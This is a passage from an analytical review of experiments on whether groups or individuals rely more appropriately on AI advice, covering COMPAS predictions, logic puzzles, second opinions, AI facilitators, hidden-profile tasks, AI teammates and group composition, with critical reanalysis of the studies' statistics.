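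| Over-reliance (agreement when the AI was wrong) | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance (disagreement when the AI was right) | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the COMPAS score more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. All three differences in reliance are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. Accuracy differed little because COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the profiles from which the researchers drew these cases. The groups gained about 7.4 percentage points by accepting more correct predictions and lost about 6.5 by accepting more incorrect ones. The same behaviour with an AI that was right 90% of the time would have looked like good judgement, because it would have put the groups about ten percentage points ahead of the individuals.

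Groups did have the advantage of being more confident when they correctly overruled the AI, with members rating their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. Confidence didn't differ reliably in the other cases, such as when people wrongly rejected a correct prediction. Groups were also about equally accurate for Black and white defendants (56.9% and 58.7%), whereas individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white defendants. When a decision turned out to be right, group members gave the AI more of the credit than individuals did.

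Two features of the sample complicate the comparison. First, the software moved 22 people, almost a quarter of the individuals, to the individual arm when no group had formed after a five-minute wait. They probably differed from the other individuals mainly in when they logged on, and the two arms had performed alike during practice. Second, and more seriously, only 49 of the groups had three members. The other 43 had shrunk to two because someone dropped out or the software removed an inactive member.

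The pairs matter because two people who disagree have no majority. Suppose each group member agreed with the score 60% of the time, as the lone participants did, and independently of the others. A group of three that voted would agree with the score 64.8% of the time. A pair that settled every disagreement by going with the score would agree with it 84% of the time, since both members would have to object to overrule it. With 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, the average would be 74%, close to the 73% that Chiang and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives 65% for over-reliance (they measured 68%) and 23% for under-reliance (they measured 24%). If the pairs had instead settled disagreements by tossing a coin, overall agreement would have been 63%.

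So the groups' greater reliance could have come almost entirely from using the score to break ties, rather than from members talking one another into trusting it. Some groups did use the score this way, according to the chat logs. The close fit doesn't prove this explanation, because real members weren't independent and other processes could produce the same totals. Comparing the pairs with the groups of three would test it, since the effect should be much larger in the pairs if the explanation is right.

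The second comparison suggests the opposite. Natali and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to groups of four working face to face. The chatbot was a mock-up with scripted answers and reasons, and it was right on 13 puzzles. The researchers ordered its answers to build trust before testing it, so the first nine were correct and six of the last ten were wrong. As the previous section described, everyone answered privately first, and only some groups talked before they saw the AI's answer.

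Individuals finished with 69.14% of the puzzles right, compared with 78.95% for groups that saw the AI first and 75% for groups that talked first. Groups also abandoned correct answers for wrong advice significantly less often than individuals did, but they didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected correct advice. Yet group members reported more trust in AI afterwards than individuals did.

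The evidence behind these figures is thin. The paper reports six groups, which fits its total of 46 students, but its statistics imply seven, three that saw the AI first and four that talked first. It reports an average of 2.71 women per group, which is 19 divided by seven. A test on the groups that talked first has 75 degrees of freedom. For this kind of test, that means 76 answers, which is what four groups solving 19 puzzles would give.

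Whichever number is correct, over-reliance could occur only on the six puzzles where the AI was wrong, so the seven groups had at most 42 opportunities to over-rely. The researchers tested each final score against the AI's accuracy and found no significant differences. Together, the seven groups got about 77% right, against 69% for individuals. Even if every answer were independent, which is a generous assumption because the same few groups answered all the puzzles, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time.

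Natali and colleagues conclude that talking with peers helped performance most, but their figures for the groups that talked first don't support this. Those groups would have made 38 errors if their private answers had been combined by confidence. They made 32 after discussion and 19 after seeing the AI's advice. The larger improvement therefore came after the AI's advice, though the groups also had another minute to talk at that point.

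The comparison of the two orders is weaker still. The groups that saw the AI first finished 3.95 percentage points ahead, which is less than one puzzle out of 19. They had also started ahead, with 57.89% of answers right against 50%, so the groups that talked first improved more. Groups that saw the AI first had two minutes to discuss its answer, while groups that talked first had only one minute left to weigh it. The researchers conjecture that early discussion may have entrenched a shared view and led groups to give the AI less weight. Groups that talked first did follow wrong advice less and reject right advice more, but having half as much time to change their minds might be enough to explain both.

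### A second opinion without a group

One part of group discussion is learning that somebody else disagrees with the AI. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, isolated this part. Online workers decided alone, without discussion, whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from a classifier that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw the answer of another worker, who had judged the review earlier without seeing the classifier's answer.

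In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. When it came from peers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about six. Both effects were larger when the peers disagreed with the AI more often. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

Second opinions reduced over-reliance by 12 points and increased under-reliance by six, which together amount to a loss of about 1.6 points of accuracy. The increase in under-reliance mattered more because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so people had three times as many opportunities to under-rely on it as to over-rely on it. At the same rates, second opinions would improve accuracy only with an AI that is right less than about 66% of the time. The AI of late 2026 is often far more accurate than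 that, so routinely adding a dissenting colleague could easily do more harm than good.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. This made no significant difference, so the effect seems to depend on the content of the disagreement rather than on whether it comes from a person. A third experiment, with 336 people, offered second opinions only on request. Under-reliance still rose across the participants as a whole, most of whom never asked for one. The 31 people who did ask, and whose peers usually agreed with the AI, over-relied less than similar participants without the option (47% against 61%), and their under-reliance didn't rise significantly. This is promising, but people who ask may differ from those who don't in ways that matching on age, education and similar traits can't remove.

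Other people can also reduce reliance by watching. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers received recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time. When a human resources specialist could see how much they relied on it, the share who were more accurate than the AI fell from 24.7% to 18.5%. The specialist was an evaluator rather than a teammate, so being watched by teammates may have a weaker effect, or none.

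### What experiments with live language models add

None of the newer experiments with real language models fully compares individuals with groups. Gor and colleagues' quiz tournaments come closest to measuring appropriate reliance. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time, and missed a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7% after they saw answers from two AIs. Individuals usually do much worse, but the players were 23 experienced competitors, they could compare two AIs, and nobody played the same questions alone. The players' skill may explain the low error rates just as well as teamwork does.

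Two experiments on AI facilitators compare groups only with other groups, not with people working alone, so neither can show whether groups are more or less easily misled than individuals. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay and Rothschild, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 live groups had to choose a city for a sporting event, with the relevant facts scattered among the members. A GPT-4o facilitator led members to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least engaged. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares a facilitator for the whole group with one for individual members.

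In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Lakhani and colleagues randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. This is evidence about whether AI can stand in for a colleague, but performance on an open-ended product problem doesn't show how often people accepted wrong advice from the AI.

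Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers to forecast Nvidia's share price, then had them either consult ChatGPT or talk with peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked with peers became more cautious and more accurate. However, no group used ChatGPT, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the peers had read its forecast together. It also covered only one share, and caution improves accuracy only when optimistic forecasts turn out to be wrong.

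### Why the results conflict

That leaves two direct comparisons with opposite results, plus the experiments on second opinions. The results of those experiments are closer to Natali's than to Chiang's. The three studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues | Lu and colleagues (first experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with a lone user | two or three people who must agree | four people who give one answer | one person who sees a peer's verdict |
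| Task | predicting reoffending | logic puzzles | classifying film reviews |
| AI | risk score, right on 56.7% | scripted chatbot, right on 68.4% | classifier, right on 75% |
| Measure of over-reliance | agreement with a wrong AI | change from a right to a wrong answer | agreement with a wrong AI |
| Medium | anonymous text chat | face to face | no conversation |
| Sample | 326 online workers | 46 students | 428 online workers |
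| Who judged before seeing the AI's answer | nobody | every member | the peer only |
| Over-reliance compared with a lone user | higher | lower | lower |

Differences in how the studies measured over-reliance may explain some of the conflict between their results, but can't explain all of it. Chiang counted all agreement with a wrong prediction, while Natali counted only correct answers that people gave up. But Lu's team also counted agreement and found the opposite effect from Chiang. In Chiang's pilot study, people who never saw the score agreed with it 42.3% of the time, so a good part of the agreement in both arms was probably coincidence. Coincidence would not make groups agree more than individuals, though, unless discussion itself moved people towards the score's answers.

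A difference in AI accuracy doesn't explain the pattern well either. Groups relied heavily on COMPAS, the least accurate of the AIs, when they should have relied on it least if they were simply good at noticing how reliable an AI is. An experiment by Jones and colleagues showed that feedback teaches individuals to discount a bad adviser, but Chiang gave individuals and groups the same feedback during practice. No experiment has varied the AI's accuracy while comparing individuals with groups.

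The type of task may be a better explanation. Logic puzzles are intellective tasks, so a member who sees the answer can often prove the AI wrong, but nobody can prove that a stranger will or won't commit a crime in the next two years. Pilot participants were right about the defendants in Chiang's study only 47.5% of the time without help, so a group member who doubted the score had little basis for arguing against it. This is a conjecture, since neither study compared the two kinds of task.

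Explanations based on the medium and the sample are also conjectures. Anonymous workers in a one-off chat may have had little reason to keep arguing for 40 cents, whereas students in the same room could see one another hesitate and may have cared more about getting the puzzle right. The number of members may also matter if the tie-breaking calculation above is correct, because four people are much less likely than two to split evenly.

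The most convincing explanation is that other people protect against over-reliance when they have formed a view before seeing the AI's answer. All of Natali's students had done so, as had the peers whose verdicts Lu showed to participants. None of Chiang's participants had, because the score was on the screen from the start, and her team lists this as a limit on how far the results apply. The experiments on individuals also fit this explanation, since people kept their correct answers far more often in the studies where they had answered first. It is the only one of these explanations that accounts for the direction of all three results by itself.

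This explanation is still a conjecture. Natali's comparison of the two orders doesn't test it, because both kinds of group wrote down private answers before they saw the AI's advice, and only the timing of the discussion differed. A proper test would have individuals and groups do the same task, with half of each answering before they see the AI's output. If the explanation holds, the charity's board would be more at risk of over-relying on the AI than any of its members working alone when all five read the recommendation together, and less at risk if each of them had ranked the three schools beforehand.

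## How an AI's contribution moves through a group discussion

Once a group has an AI's answer, members can quote it, argue with it, ignore it or fall back on it when they get stuck. Most studies of this stage recorded what people said to one another, not whether they followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. These studies are therefore better evidence of how an AI changes a conversation than of how it changes reliance.

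### Opening the discussion, backing a view and breaking a tie

Chiang and colleagues read the chat logs of the groups that had used the COMPAS score to predict reoffending. Many groups began with the AI's prediction. In one, the first message was "I agree with the machine prediction". In others, someone opened by summarizing the main facts about the defendant and then gave the AI's prediction. Some of these groups spent the whole conversation on whether the prediction made sense, so they were evaluating it before any member had argued for a prediction of their own.

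Other members analysed the defendant's profile first, then cited the prediction in support. One wrote that a defendant had been "squeaky clean for 42 years" and added that the machine agreed. A colleague can see this as two separate reasons, although the prediction may well reflect the same clean record.

A "risk analysis bot" had posted the AI's prediction at the top of each chat, but some members posted it again. Chiang and colleagues suggest that other members may have seen those who reposted it as defenders of the AI and felt pressure to agree. A few groups discussed how far to trust the AI. Others never mentioned it, but it could still have influenced them because everyone had seen its prediction before writing anything.

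In the logs, groups also used the AI to break ties. In one chat, a member hesitantly thought that a man who had stolen a car would reoffend, and another said he wouldn't. A third proposed to "just go with the machine" since they couldn't agree, and the first gave way. In a different group, one member began by saying that the case "could go either way" and that the machine predicted a new offence. Another member objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that he had committed the first in his youth. The other two agreed at once.

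Chiang and colleagues conjecture from exchanges like these that groups accept the AI's answer when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member confidently disagrees. This would explain why their groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, yet felt surer of themselves when they correctly overruled it. But the evidence is a handful of quotations, and the researchers did not report how often each pattern occurred or measure members' confidence before the discussion.

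Even if the conjecture is right, a confident objector helps only when confident people are more likely to be right. Suppose a group answering yes-or-no questions follows the AI unless someone confidently objects, in which case it follows the objector. If the AI is right with probability *a*, this rule is more accurate than always following the AI only if objectors are more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely to speak up when the AI is wrong as when it is right. With COMPAS, which was right on 56.7% of the profiles, a ratio just above 1.3 would have been enough. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19.

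### Facts that only one member knows

An objector can also be the only person who knows the fact that matters. Suppose three members of the charity's board must choose between two schools, and every relevant fact counts equally. All three know the same two facts in favour of the first school. Three facts favour the second, but each member knows only one of them, and each knows a different one. Each member therefore knows two facts for the first school and one for the second, so all three would vote for the first, although together they know more facts in favour of the second.

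Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Discussion can fail to reveal it because facts that everyone already knows are more likely to come up. If each of three members has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know will come up 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), and a fact that only one knows will come up 50% of the time. All three private facts will come up in only one discussion in eight. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings that members also tend to negotiate over the preferences they arrived with, repeat shared facts more than private ones, and give more credit to facts that a colleague can confirm.

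A generative AI could help by supplying the missing facts, for instance because it has read every application in full. It could also help without having any of them, by getting members to say what they know.

Zercher and colleagues tested an AI that supplies facts. They had 215 students in 81 teams choose the best of four airline pilot candidates in face-to-face discussions of up to 30 minutes. The candidates had 40 attributes in total, some known to the whole team and others to only one member. In 25 teams, three students worked without AI. In another 28, three students could consult Alex, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 that had all 40 attributes and recommended the right candidate. In the last 28, Alex replaced the third student, had only that student's share of the information, and recommended a wrong candidate. Nobody told the teams how much of the information Alex had.

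Teams with the fully informed chatbot chose the right pilot more often than all-human teams did, while teams with the partly informed chatbot did not. This is relevant to reliance because the fully informed chatbot gave correct advice and the partly informed one gave wrong advice. But each team made only one decision, with one version of the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether any team could tell good advice from bad.

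The students' preferences before the discussion are more revealing. The published percentages and test statistics imply the following counts of teams that chose the right pilot.

| | At least one member preferred the right pilot beforehand | No member did |
|---|---|---|
| All-human teams | 6 of 11 | 1 of 14 |
| Teams with the partly informed chatbot | 8 of 11 | 0 of 17 |

No team overcame the chatbot's wrong advice unless at least one member had favoured the right pilot beforehand, in which case most teams did. This fits Chiang's conjecture about objectors and the idea that a view formed before seeing the AI's answer protects a group. However, the all-human teams show much the same pattern, so an early supporter may help a team find the right answer whether or not an AI is recommending a wrong one. With the fully informed chatbot, by contrast, early preferences for the right pilot did not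 predict success.

Teams in both AI conditions exchanged more information after consulting Alex. Those with the partly informed version had the most intensive discussions and questioned its responses more than twice as often per person as teams with the fully informed version. They were still right in only eight of 28 cases, about the same rate as teams without AI (seven of 25). They had good reason to doubt Alex's recommendation, but it also had accurate facts that neither student knew and so neither could confirm. The best response was to reject its choice of pilot but accept its facts, which is harder than trusting or distrusting it altogether.

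*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* reports a test of an AI that only manages the discussion. In each of 138 online groups, three strangers had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Each member saw six ratings per candidate, four that everyone saw and two that nobody else did. A facilitator running on GPT-5 summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group agreed quickly. It was not given the ratings or told which candidate was best.

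All three members voted for the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) without the facilitator and in 26 of 46 (56.5%) with it. The result with the facilitator was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Alsobay and Rothschild tested an earlier facilitator that increased sharing but did not reliably improve decisions.

It isn't clear that better sharing produced the gain. Groups without AI mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings of the best candidate. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3, while those with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which is not reliably different from 1.7. Yet the private facilitators raised success as much as the shared one did.

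The scoring may be part of the explanation. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and both kinds of facilitator made unanimous votes much more likely. A facilitator that merely encouraged agreement could raise this score while producing more unanimous mistakes. The facilitator also had no informed recommendation to give, so the experiment does not show how readily the groups would have followed one.

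### The AI's share of the conversation

An AI that talks a lot may leave members less room to contribute what they know. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 teams of two students and GPT-4 with 37 all-human teams, mostly of three. The teams had 20 minutes to rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival after a crash landing. The researchers used one kind of software to count types of words in the chats, and another to compare the meaning of each message with earlier ones and so estimate how much speakers responded to others, repeated themselves or added something new.

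The AI's messages were nearly three times as long as the students', although it was instructed to keep them short. They also contained more leadership and planning language and more repetition. Students who worked with the AI used more social language than students in all-human teams and were no less responsive to their teammates.

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon et al., July 2026), a later experiment by some of the same researchers, did find a loss of responsiveness. According to Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, the experiment compared 16 teams of two undergraduates and an AI with 17 all-human teams of three. Each team spent 18 minutes discussing by text a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI, a small Gemini model with a fixed persona, talked more than anyone else and added the least new information. Students who worked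 with it responded less to one another and reported less belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt. These effects appeared early in the session.

The two results may be compatible. Choi and colleagues measured students' responsiveness to all their teammates, including the AI in groups that had one. If students answered the AI more and each other less, their total responsiveness would stay the same while their responsiveness to each other fell. The tasks and models also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

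Graffius points out a more basic problem, which is that the AI replaced a person. Students in the all-human teams had two people to respond to, while students with the AI had only one. Measuring each student separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Adding the AI to teams of three people, or comparing teams that had the AI with pairs working without it, would show how much of the effect comes from the AI and how much from the missing teammate. The researchers also didn't vary how much the AI talked, so its dominance may not be what made students feel less valued.

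Neither experiment recorded whether students followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. The loss of status could still affect reliance, because a member who feels less valued may be less willing to voice a doubt, and groups seem to need someone to voice doubts when the AI is wrong. Nobody has tested this link.

The effects of a single session may not last either. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams that worked with an AI teammate in weekly sessions over five weeks. Their platform limited the AI to roughly 30% of turns, slightly more than an equal share in a team of three students and an AI. In some teams the AI questioned quick agreement, and in others it drew in quiet members. Students rated the AI that drew in quiet members less helpful throughout, but teams with that version rated their own collaboration lower at first and higher by the end.

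The students' ratings of the AI's helpfulness were more closely related to what it had done in that session than to their prior attitudes to AI. This is encouraging, because people can't rely on an AI appropriately if their opinion of it never changes with its behaviour. But people can find an AI helpful without following it when it is right. The study also had no all-human teams for comparison, so it can't show whether the loss of belonging fades with time.

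### Borrowed words and borrowed attention

An AI can influence a group even when its members reject its advice. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) looked for this influence in how people talk to one another. In the first experiment, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to be either warm or formal. Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

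People who work on the same complaints will share some vocabulary anyway, so Riedl and colleagues compared each participant's speech with the words their own version of ChatGPT had used and with the words the other version had given somebody else. On average, 3.00 words per utterance matched the participant's own version and 2.79 matched the other. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about one extra borrowed word in every five utterances. The researchers' own estimate was higher, at roughly one in a typical utterance of 20 words. Participants were also speaking to an interviewer rather than a teammate, and the team they discussed was imaginary.

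In their second experiment, 20 real teams of three or four people (69 people in all) worked on a puzzle by video call for 40 minutes. At fixed intervals they heard recorded messages from an AI "Puzzle Master". Its hints were either helpful, or useless and misleading, and its voice was either human or robotic. Right after a message, teams talked more about whatever it had mentioned. They also adopted the AI's names for the main parts of the puzzle, using them six percentage points more on average.

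Most participants did not see this AI as a teammate, and they generally did not trust it. Riedl and colleagues conclude that its influence was largely unconscious. They also argue that teams resisted an unhelpful AI's vocabulary on the central parts of the task and adopted it only on minor ones. Their estimates support this second claim when the AI had a robotic voice. When the unhelpful AI sounded human, adoption of its central terms was about 11 percentage points, not reliably less than the 15 points for the helpful AI with the same voice. With five teams in each condition, neither figure is precise. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) examines the related influence of AI personas that teammates do not recognise as AI.

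Riedl and colleagues did not measure how often teams acted on good or bad hints. A team can use the AI's word for something without accepting what the AI said about it, and a shared word can make coordination easier. Shifts in attention seem more important. If an AI tells the charity's board that the decision is about value for money, the board may reject the school it recommends and still spend the half-hour comparing costs. The measures of reliance from earlier in this report would record that the board overruled the AI, even though the AI chose the subject of the discussion.

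### Who keeps the work on track

Groups also have to manage their own work by agreeing on a plan, noticing when they are stuck and checking that everybody understands. An AI that takes over some of this could leave members less practised at catching its mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration Reconfigures Group Regulation from Socially Shared to Hybrid Co-Regulation* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied how an AI affects this self-management by randomly assigning 71 university students, in 23 groups of three and one pair, to work with or without GPT-4o mini. The groups discussed a case of academic misconduct and planned a shopping route. The AI asked for reasons and examples, invited quieter members to speak, summarised the discussion and moved the group on, but offered no solutions.

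The researchers divided each discussion into episodes, each about one problem in managing the work. They coded whether the group handled the problem jointly, one member guided another, or both. They left out the AI's own messages, so the figures cover only what the students did.

| Share of episodes | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Joint management only | 94% | 8% |
| Both joint management and individual guidance | 6% | 85% |
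| Individual guidance only | 0% | 7% |

Adding the first two rows shows that students managed the work jointly in 93% of episodes with the AI and in all episodes without it, so the fall from 94% to 8% does not mean that joint management collapsed. They negotiated strategy together about equally often in both conditions. The AI groups added individual guidance. Members told one another what to do in 81% of episodes, compared with 6% without the AI, and offered encouragement in 84%, compared with none. They may have been imitating the AI, which thanked people by name and suggested next steps, much as Riedl's participants picked up the AI's vocabulary.

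The researchers found no reliable difference in any type of individual message, so the experiment doesn't show that students handed the monitoring of their work to the AI. If they had, they would probably have checked progress, time and understanding less often themselves. The experiment also provides little evidence about reliance, because the AI gave no answers for students to follow or reject.

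Handing over control remains a reasonable worry for longer use. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* warns that groups could get used to such help and lose some of their ability to organise themselves. To test this, researchers could let groups work with an AI facilitator for several weeks, then remove it and give them an AI answer containing a mistake. If those groups missed the mistake more often than groups that had always managed their own discussions, the help would have weakened their ability to check AI answers.

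## Who is in the group: knowledge, diversity, size and access to the AI

The evidence is mixed on whether a group is more likely to catch an AI's mistakes if it is large, includes an expert or brings together people who think differently. Few of the studies measured whether groups followed the AI when they should have. Most recorded the quality of the group's work or how often it agreed with the AI.

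### Knowledge and expertise

The more accurate the members are, the fewer of them need to object before the group should overrule the AI (see the calculation in an earlier section). An expert should therefore defer to the AI less than a novice should, provided the expert is more accurate on the question at hand.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people from an online platform. Everyone took a short training module on praising students, then judged whether tutors' messages to a student who had solved a maths problem were effective praise. They worked individually, on 20 messages without AI and 80 with GPT-4's verdict. The verdict was right 80% of the time and appeared alone, with written reasoning, with highlighted words, or with both. The table's figures with AI are averages over these four displays.

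| | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Lay people without AI | Lay people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors where GPT-4 was wrong | 52% | 70% | 54% | 80% |
| Errors where GPT-4 was right | 25% | 18% | 22% | 11% |
| Overall accuracy | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that novices over-rely on AI and experts under-rely on it. With AI, the tutors did make fewer errors than lay people where GPT-4 was wrong and more where it was right. But the results without AI suggest that the tutors were no better at telling its good advice from its bad. GPT-4 changed their judgements less, whether it was right or wrong. On balance, it led tutors to give up about 37% of the correct judgements it could have spoiled and to fix about 28% of the errors it could have corrected, compared with 56% and 52% for lay people.

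The tutors' accuracy did not justify this caution. Without AI, they were no more accurate than the lay people, and either group would have scored 80% by copying GPT-4 every time. The training module may have removed whatever advantage the tutors had. The tutors were also younger (22 on average, compared with 39), so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Written reasoning made both groups follow GPT-4 more, whether it was right or wrong.

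*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a similar earlier result, in which professional forecasters gave less weight to algorithms' advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. It also raises the possibility that an AI that sometimes declines to answer would appeal to people who see themselves as experts but put off those who don't. In a mixed group, one such refusal could make some members more willing to accept the AI's advice and others less willing.

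No experiment seems to have directly tested whether a group listens to its only expert when she disagrees with the AI. Chiang's chat logs suggest that groups defer to a confident objector, but the tutors show that people with expert training can resist an AI without being more accurate than anyone else. A group would therefore do better to consider how often the expert has been right about similar questions.

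The charity's board may also never ask the former teacher. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that using language models for work tasks makes people less inclined to seek help from colleagues. Whether the AI had access to the organisation's own knowledge made no clear difference. The study measured intentions rather than observed behaviour, and it concerned help between colleagues rather than a live discussion. Still, if the board gets a full answer from the AI before anyone thinks of asking the former teacher, her knowledge of the district may not come up.

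### Different ways of thinking

People who think alike tend to miss the same errors, so a group with varied ways of thinking should be more likely to notice when the AI is wrong. Its members should also disagree more, which could increase the group's reliance on the AI if they use it to break ties.

Chiang and colleagues examined this in an exploratory analysis of the groups that used COMPAS. A few days before the main experiment, each worker had judged eight defendants without AI. Four were Black and four white, and four faced felony charges and four misdemeanour charges. Their other details were almost identical. The researchers then calculated two numbers for each worker:

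race belief = share of Black defendants predicted to reoffend − share of white defendants predicted to reoffend

charge belief = share of felony defendants predicted to reoffend − share of misdemeanour defendants predicted to reoffend

The researchers treated the two numbers as an arrow on a flat surface and called this arrow the worker's cognitive style. To compare two workers, they took the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They classed a group as highly diverse if every pair of members had a negative cosine.

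The 13 highly diverse groups agreed with COMPAS on 60% of decisions, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups (*p* = 0.033). Individuals working alone had also agreed with it 60% of the time. The diverse groups were not reliably more accurate than the others, but accuracy was a poor test here because COMPAS was right only slightly more than half the time. A group that agreed with it 15 percentage points less often, regardless of whether it was right, would lose only two percentage points of accuracy.

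The finding is fragile, as Chiang and colleagues warn. Thirteen groups made only 78 decisions, so the gap comes to about 12 decisions. The researchers also compared the two kinds of group on many other measures and found no reliable difference on most. With that many comparisons, one or two could easily fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. Another significant result was that the diverse groups, when shown two profiles identical except for race, tended to see the Black defendant as the lower risk. The average for that result, −0.231, is what a net difference of three groups out of 13 would produce.

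The measure is crude because it ignores the length of the arrows. Suppose one worker predicts that only one of the eight defendants will reoffend, a Black man charged with a felony, and another predicts that only a white man charged with a misdemeanour will. They agree about the other six defendants, yet their cosine is −1, the greatest difference possible. The measure also covers only beliefs about race and charges, a narrow part of how people think.

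Group size also complicates the comparison, because a group of three counts as diverse only if all three of its pairs pass the test. If the arrows pointed in random directions, half of all pairs would count as diverse, but only one in sixteen groups of three would. The 13 diverse groups may therefore have been mostly pairs, though the published comparison doesn't separate the two sizes. Chiang's groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, and the earlier suggestion was that pairs used it to break ties. If so, diverse pairs should have followed it especially often, since they had more disagreements to settle. They seem to have followed it less, which is a modest reason to doubt that suggestion.

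### Unequal knowledge and group size

Uneven knowledge should help a group that knows whom to listen to, but otherwise have little effect. Suppose the members of one three-person group are each right 70% of the time, while those of another are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, which gives the same average. Each group works with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. If both groups overrule the AI only when all three members object, the first is right 84.7% of the time and the second 85.1%. If the second group instead ignores the member who is guessing, and overrules the AI whenever the other two both object, it is right 90.2% of the time. Most of this gain comes from its best member, who would be right 90% of the time alone.

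In a study of 196 economics undergraduates, groups with a wider spread of prior knowledge produced worse solutions when working with ChatGPT. The students solved macroeconomics problems in groups of five to eight, without AI in the first half of a semester and with ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, in the second. The researchers graded the solutions from four of the sessions with AI on accuracy, use of economic models and depth of analysis, and measured prior knowledge by marks in an earlier mathematics course. Groups with higher average marks produced better solutions, as did larger groups.

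The HSE Institute of Education repeats the researchers' advice that teachers should put students who work with AI in larger groups with similar knowledge. This advice goes further than the evidence. The study graded solutions, so it doesn't show whether groups with uneven knowledge accepted more of ChatGPT's errors, rejected more of its good suggestions, or just had more trouble working together. Large groups and well-prepared students may also do better without AI, so comparing the same relationships in the first half of the semester would show whether the AI had anything to do with them. The 196 students make at most 39 groups of this size, which isn't many for separating the effects of average knowledge, spread of knowledge and group size.

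*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026), a paper on how people and generative AI share knowledge, cites a 2021 finding by Fügener and colleagues that AI benefits smaller groups but may reduce the performance of larger ones because members contribute less unique knowledge.

Relying on the same AI could help a small group but harm a larger one. If members are each right 70% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time in a group of three, 83.7% in a group of five and 87.4% in a group of seven. If every member instead follows the advice of one AI that is right 80% of the time, a group of any size is also right 80% of the time. This is an improvement for the group of three but a loss for the groups of five and seven.

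This doesn't necessarily contradict the macroeconomics study. The students discussed their problems and handed in one worked solution, so a larger group could divide the work and had more people to check it, neither of which is possible when people vote on separate answers.

### Mixed professions

Members can also bring different professional knowledge, as in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the field experiment at Procter & Gamble. Every pair consisted of one person from research and development and one from a commercial department such as marketing. They met remotely for one day between May and July 2024 to work on real problems from their own business units. Those with AI used a tool based on GPT-4 and had an hour's training. Specialists rated the solutions without knowing who had produced them or how.

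The table gives average quality in standard deviations above that of people working alone without AI.

| | Solutions | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without AI | 154 | 0 |
| Pairs without AI | 115 | 0.24 |
| Individuals with AI | 155 | 0.37 |
| Pairs with AI | 126 | 0.39 |

On average, pairs with AI did about as well as individuals with AI, and not reliably better than pairs without it (*p* = 0.24). They were more likely than individuals without AI to produce a solution in the top tenth (about 15% compared with 5.8%), but their advantage over pairs without AI on this measure could also have been due to chance.

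Among people working alone without AI, research staff proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff more market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. Pairs without AI tended to submit solutions that were either clearly technical or clearly commercial, which Lakhani and colleagues think reflects the view of the more influential partner. Pairs with AI produced a more even spread between the two. Among people who rarely worked on new products, those working alone with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those working alone without it, while pairs without AI had almost no advantage over people working alone without it.

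However, the experiment can't show whether mixing professions helps a group use AI well, because it had no pairs from the same profession. If AI makes the two professions' proposals more alike, it may also reduce the variety of views that would help a pair notice the AI's mistakes. The experiment did not test this possibility.

One result does concern judgement. Everyone produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI and 20% for a random choice. People with AI still chose better ideas on average, because all of their ideas tended to be better. Lakhani and colleagues suggest that the AI's approval may have weakened people's critical judgement, or that people knew ideas developed with AI less thoroughly than their own. They also note that people may not have used the AI to choose, so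 a poor choice is not necessarily over-reliance.

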